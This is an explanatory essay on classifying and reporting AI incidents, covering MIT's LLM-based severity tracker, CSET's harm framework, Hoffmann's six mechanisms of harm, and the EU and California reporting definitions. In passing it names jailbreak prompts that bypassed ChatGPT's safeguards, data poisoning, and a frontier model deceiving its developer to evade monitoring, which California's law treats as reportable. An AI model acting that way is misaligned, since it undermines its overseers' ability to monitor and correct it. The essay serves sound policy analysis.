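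MIT's AI Incident Tracker avoids the shortage of annotators by using a language model, and MIT reports that the tracker has classified every incident in the database. The finding by Sidhu and colleagues therefore holds only for human coding.

The original tool, described by Mylius (2025) in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, used a language model to read the reports on an incident, summarize them and identify the harms. The model then rated the severity of each harm in a separate step, without seeing the original reports, because commentary in the reports had contributed to mistakes. Its ten harm categories were based on CSET's and included physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement. MIT has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

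Rating each of the 13 categories separately is more informative than the single rating used in 2021, since an incident can cause severe financial harm but no physical harm. But "negligible", the lowest of the five levels, includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so counting those ratings would greatly exaggerate the number of small harms. Mylius also warns against treating the same level in two categories as equally bad. Because the tool rates one incident at a time, it misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

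It is unclear how well the ratings match human judgment. In 2025, Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20 percent of incidents might have a severity rating that differs from a human's by one or two points on a five-point scale.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful test. Two experts independently rated the severity of each of ten incidents in all ten original categories, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. MIT measured their agreement with a weighted kappa, which lowers the score more for large disagreements than for small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Their agreement was 0.31, which MIT calls only "fair". The experts then discussed their differences and agreed on a joint rating for each pair.

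Several of the eight language models MIT tested matched the joint answers at least as well as the experts had matched each other. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the models are accurate, because the experts' own agreement was low and the test covered only ten incidents. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models that did best on severity, was the least consistent overall. When MIT ran it three times on the same incidents, its classifications matched only 69 percent of the time on average, compared with 94 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

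MIT plans a study with more incidents. For now, its ratings are more useful for finding incidents that may have been serious than for deciding which of two similar incidents was worse.

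## What policy proposals and later research made of it

Later work on AI incidents cites the framework behind CSET's *Understanding AI Harms* far more than the explainer itself. Web searches for the explainer's title and for its URL found no document that cites it. Such searches can easily miss a footnote in congressional testimony or in comments to an agency, so an official may still have used it.

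The later use of Hoffmann and Frase's framework paper is easier to trace. Abercrombie and colleagues cite the paper on the difficulty of dealing with tangible and intangible harm, and Sidhu and colleagues describe its framework as one of the main ways to classify incidents by the harm they cause. CSET's later papers also build on it. All of these citations come from researchers, so they do not show that any government adopted the framework.

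### An echo in *AI Harmonics*

The research paper *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) seems to borrow from the explainer. It states that all AI harms, "whether caused, probable, implied, or speculative, are significant". The explainer has almost the same sentence, with "occurred" in place of "caused". The paper's introduction also closely follows the explainer's wording on simple and complex harms and on the Dutch benefits case. Its 65 references include neither the explainer nor the framework paper. The explainer is the likely source, though the wording could have come through another text.

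Vei and colleagues took 816 annotations from AIAAIC's repository, each recording a type of harm and a group it affected, such as workers or users. They ranked nine groups by how severely AI could harm them. For each type of harm, they plotted the cumulative share of annotations against each group's rank divided by nine, and used the area under the curve as a score from 0 to 1. Their method does not use the exposure levels.

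The score is essentially an average rank. A type of harm that fell equally on all nine groups would score 0.5. Political and economic harm scored highest, and financial harm and loss of autonomy scored lowest. The top and bottom of the list stayed the same even when Vei and colleagues randomly deleted 80 percent of the annotations.

They call this a measure of how concentrated a harm is, which is misleading, because a harm that fell entirely on the lowest-ranked group would be as concentrated as possible and still score close to 0. AIAAIC's annotators also recorded whether each harm was actual or potential, but the table used for the scores has no column for this. A potential harm therefore appears to count as much as an actual one, even though the explainer's exposure levels are meant to distinguish them.

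### CSET's proposals for reporting incidents

CSET's proposals on incident reporting have a documented link to the framework. In the first, *AI Incident Collection*, which appears to date from 2023, Frase and Dixon treat the worldwide adoption of AI as an experiment and want investigators to collect data on what goes wrong.

Their best example comes from banking, where US law requires banks to file a standard form for any transaction over $10,000. Criminals responded by finding ways to move money without triggering it. A later form, the Suspicious Activity Report, allows free text and includes categories that the Treasury updates as new schemes appear. Its data are messier but better at revealing new crimes. The same trade-off applies to CSET's harm categories, since a fixed list makes harms easy to count but may have no place for a new kind.

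Frase and Dixon also suggest that reporting rules vary with the incident. A death might require a quick report of the basic facts, followed by an analysis of the cause. Police might have to report every AI incident, however small, while nobody would have to report a robot vacuum cleaner stuck on the stairs.

They divide reporting into three types:

- **Mandatory** reports are consistent and detailed, but they burden small organizations and usually require legislation.
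- **Voluntary** reports are less of a burden, but companies can leave out whatever makes them look bad.
- **Citizen** reports, from journalists, academics and the public, can reveal unexpected harms but rarely explain the cause.

The AI Incident Database depends mostly on citizen reports. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"* summarizes their evidence from other sectors. Voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. In transportation, independent boards investigate root causes. In cybersecurity, the US government has moved from voluntary standards toward mandates.

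By then, China, the European Union, Brazil and Canada had enacted or proposed mandatory reporting of AI incidents, but only China also provided for reports from citizens. Dixon and Frase recommended that the US government set minimum requirements for agencies to adapt, develop a standard classification and create an independent agency to investigate serious incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites their report among the work that supports incident reporting, and notes that "AI incident" still had no agreed definition in July 2025.

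### What a mandatory report should contain

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) lists the fields that a mandatory report should include. Several correspond to parts of the explainer or the framework, but few match exactly.

| Explainer or framework | Field in the 2025 list | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Technical information | Asks for documents on the system, model and training data |
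| Entity | Affected stakeholders | Also asks whether they used the system |
| Harm event or harm issue | Incident or near miss | Leaves out other harm issues |
| Tangible or intangible harm | Seven types of harm | Uses the OECD's categories |
| Direct link | No separate field | Accepts indirect links |
| Route to harm | Mechanism of harm | Separates technical factors from others |
| No severity scale | Seven severity factors | Still has no rating scale |

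Dixon and Frase left hazards, meaning unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event, out of mandatory reporting because reports of them could overwhelm the system. They suggest voluntary reporting instead. Mandatory reports would therefore cover harms that occurred or nearly occurred, but not most of what the explainer calls implied or speculative.

They also preferred the OECD's types of harm to the framework's division of harms into tangible and intangible, even though Frase had helped write the framework. They thought the division was flexible enough for new harms, but that more descriptive categories would produce more useful totals. For example, a store's facial recognition system might wrongly flag Black shoppers as likely shoplifters. The OECD's list has separate categories for the violation of their rights, their distress and any money they lose, while CSET's incident taxonomy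 has no category for the distress.

The framework requires a direct link between the AI system's behavior and the harm. Dixon and Frase instead adopt the OECD's definition of an incident, which covers harm that AI leads to "directly or indirectly". The Delhi metro crash, which Hoffmann and Frase excluded, might qualify under that definition.

The meaning of "near miss" also changed. Hoffmann and Frase describe a self-driving car that runs a red light at an empty intersection as a harm issue, but not a near miss. Dixon and Frase use a similar case, a self-driving car that ignores a stop sign when no other cars are there, as an example of a near miss. Adding CSET's near misses to those from a reporting system built on the 2025 list would therefore combine events counted under different definitions.

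The weakest field is the mechanism of harm. Dixon and Frase separate technical factors from others partly to distinguish unintentional from intentional harm. But their technical factors include data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and their other factors include weak governance, which is seldom intended to hurt anyone. A regulator would therefore need to ask about intent separately.

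### Hoffmann's six mechanisms

Hoffmann deals with intent more directly. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* divides the explainer's three routes into six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds a system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people | Ban unacceptable uses and control permitted ones, such as weapons |
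| Misuse | A user does harm the developer did not intend | 4chan users faked celebrities' voices with ElevenLabs' software | Restrict outputs or access |
| Attack | An attacker causes the system to do harm | Prompts that bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards | Avoid relying on any single part of the system |
| AI failure | The system makes errors or is biased | An Arkansas algorithm wrongly calculated home care hours for disabled people | Test the system and let people challenge its decisions |
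| Failure of human oversight | People fail to correct the system | UK officials canceled visas after a flawed check for cheating | Design the system around the limits of human attention |
| Integration harm | A working system does harm in its setting | Starbucks's scheduling tool gave workers erratic hours | Assess the effects before using the system |

The UK case shows why the extra categories help. A testing company used voice recognition to detect people who took English tests for others. Over three years, the software flagged a suspiciously high 97 percent of recordings. Two employees had to agree before the company declared a test invalid, but the company still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. Under the explainer, this is simply an unintentional harm, and the obvious remedy is a more reliable system. Hoffmann's categories show that the human check also failed.

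Integration harm also needs a different remedy. Starbucks's tool was supposed to match staffing to expected customer traffic, and better forecasts would not have given workers steadier hours. In Chicago, a gunfire detection system led to about 70 police dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers then took longer to respond to 911 calls. A city that only checked whether the system could recognize gunshots would have missed these delays.

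Hoffmann's definition of an attack also avoids a problem with the explainer's third route, harm to an AI system. The definition covers harm that results from what an AI system does, or fails to do, after a cyberattack. Copying a model from a company's servers would not count by itself, but using a hacked model to steal from its users would.

Intent remains difficult to judge. Hoffmann acknowledges that many harms fall between deliberate and accidental, such as when a developer recklessly ignores an obvious danger, and treats them as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. This is practical, but it makes unintentional harm look more common than it would if companies' internal decisions were public.

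### The check on 200 incidents

Hoffmann developed the mechanisms from the more than 200 incidents CSET had already coded. Those incidents were not a random sample, and the AI Incident Database had grown by over 50 percent since 2023. Hoffmann therefore drew 200 incidents at random and classified them by mechanism. An incident could have more than one mechanism.

AI failure contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents, or about 45 percent. With a random sample of this size, the share in the whole database is probably between 38 and 51 percent. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had built a system to do harm or misused an ordinary one. A regulator would need to act against the developer in the first case and the user in the second.

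The check shows that the mechanisms can describe newer incidents, but not that different people would apply them the same way. Hoffmann reports no second annotator or agreement score. The sample also has the same gaps as the database. Hoffmann expects it to underrepresent integration harm, which is often less dramatic than misuse, and to miss gradual harms such as students' overreliance on AI.

Better data would help with the 48 unclear cases, and Hoffmann recommends mandatory reporting that includes details of the AI system. Mitchell (2025) covered that recommendation in *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks*. Hoffmann also suggests that companies could use the mechanisms to assess risks under the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, but gives no example of a company doing so.

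### Whether more capable models do more harm

Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities", based on a series of cases in which simple, specialized systems did serious damage. Hoffmann does not calculate a correlation. Doing so from the database would be hard because outsiders often can't identify the model involved in an incident, so they can't measure its capabilities.

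Even with that information, counting incidents would not settle the question. Millions of people had used search engines and driver assistance for years before general-purpose chatbots became common, so older systems had more opportunities to cause harm. A fair comparison would need to account for how much people use each kind of system and how serious the harms are.

An archive of past incidents also provides little evidence about rare disasters. If a particular kind of catastrophe had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, a five-year archive would contain no example of it about 95 percent of the time. Concerns about the most capable models often involve harms of this kind.

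CSET's *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"* acknowledges that the pattern may change as businesses and governments adopt large general-purpose models. The evidence does support Hoffmann's narrower claim, made elsewhere in the report, that a system's tendency to do harm is "not always tied to its capabilities". This is enough to show that a law covering only the most powerful models would miss many harms that have already happened.

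### What the EU and California would require companies to report

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident", and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues quote both definitions. The EU's covers incidents and malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
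- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as death or injury caused by loss of control of a frontier model or unauthorized access to its weights. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

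The table applies these definitions to cases like those CSET uses. It ignores other limits on which systems and companies each law covers.

| Case | CSET's category | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car kills a pedestrian | Tangible harm event | Yes | No |
| The pedestrian jumps clear | Near miss | No | No |
| Hiring tool discriminates | Intangible harm | Yes, if it breaches EU rights law | No |
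| Deepfake fraud costs a firm €220,000 | Tangible harm event | Unclear | No |
| Thief copies a frontier model, but nobody is hurt | Harm issue | No | No |
| Frontier model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, raising catastrophic risk | Harm issue at most | No | Yes |

The fraud case is unclear because it depends on whether the lost money counts as serious harm to property.

Neither law covers near misses in general. California's rule on deception can apply before anyone is harmed, but only to one kind of behavior by one kind of model. Dixon and Frase's proposed reporting system would be much broader, since it would include incidents like the one in which the pedestrian jumped clear.

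The deadlines depend on how serious or urgent the incident is. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The EU is introducing the Act's requirements in stages, so they may not yet apply to a particular system. California gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted California's definition of a safety incident. An earlier version of New York's law tied the definition to a much higher threshold of harm: death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage.

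These similarities are not evidence that CSET influenced the laws. The EU's four-part definition is much closer to the OECD's than to anything in CSET's framework, and California's definition is specific to frontier models.

### Weighing benefits as well as harms

Regulators can learn what went wrong from the reports a law requires, but to decide whether to allow a system, they also need to know its benefits. In November 2023, three months after the explainer came out, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory published a framework for identifying the AI uses that most need regulators' attention. Under this framework, regulators would weigh benefits as well as harms.

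The framework also covers the likelihood and severity of harms, which the explainer does not. Dixon and Frase found that most of the schemes they examined had no systematic way to judge severity, and that this framework was the exception. But it is for assessing uses of AI rather than past incidents, so it could not replace CSET's categories in a database.

If an X-ray tool misses disease more often in poor patients, the explainer would help a regulator identify the harm, the patients affected and the strength of the evidence. To decide whether hospitals should stop using the tool, the regulator would also need to know how many cases it finds that doctors would otherwise miss. If the tool mostly helps wealthier patients, an overall benefit could hide the harm to poorer ones, so the regulator should record who benefits as carefully as who is harmed.
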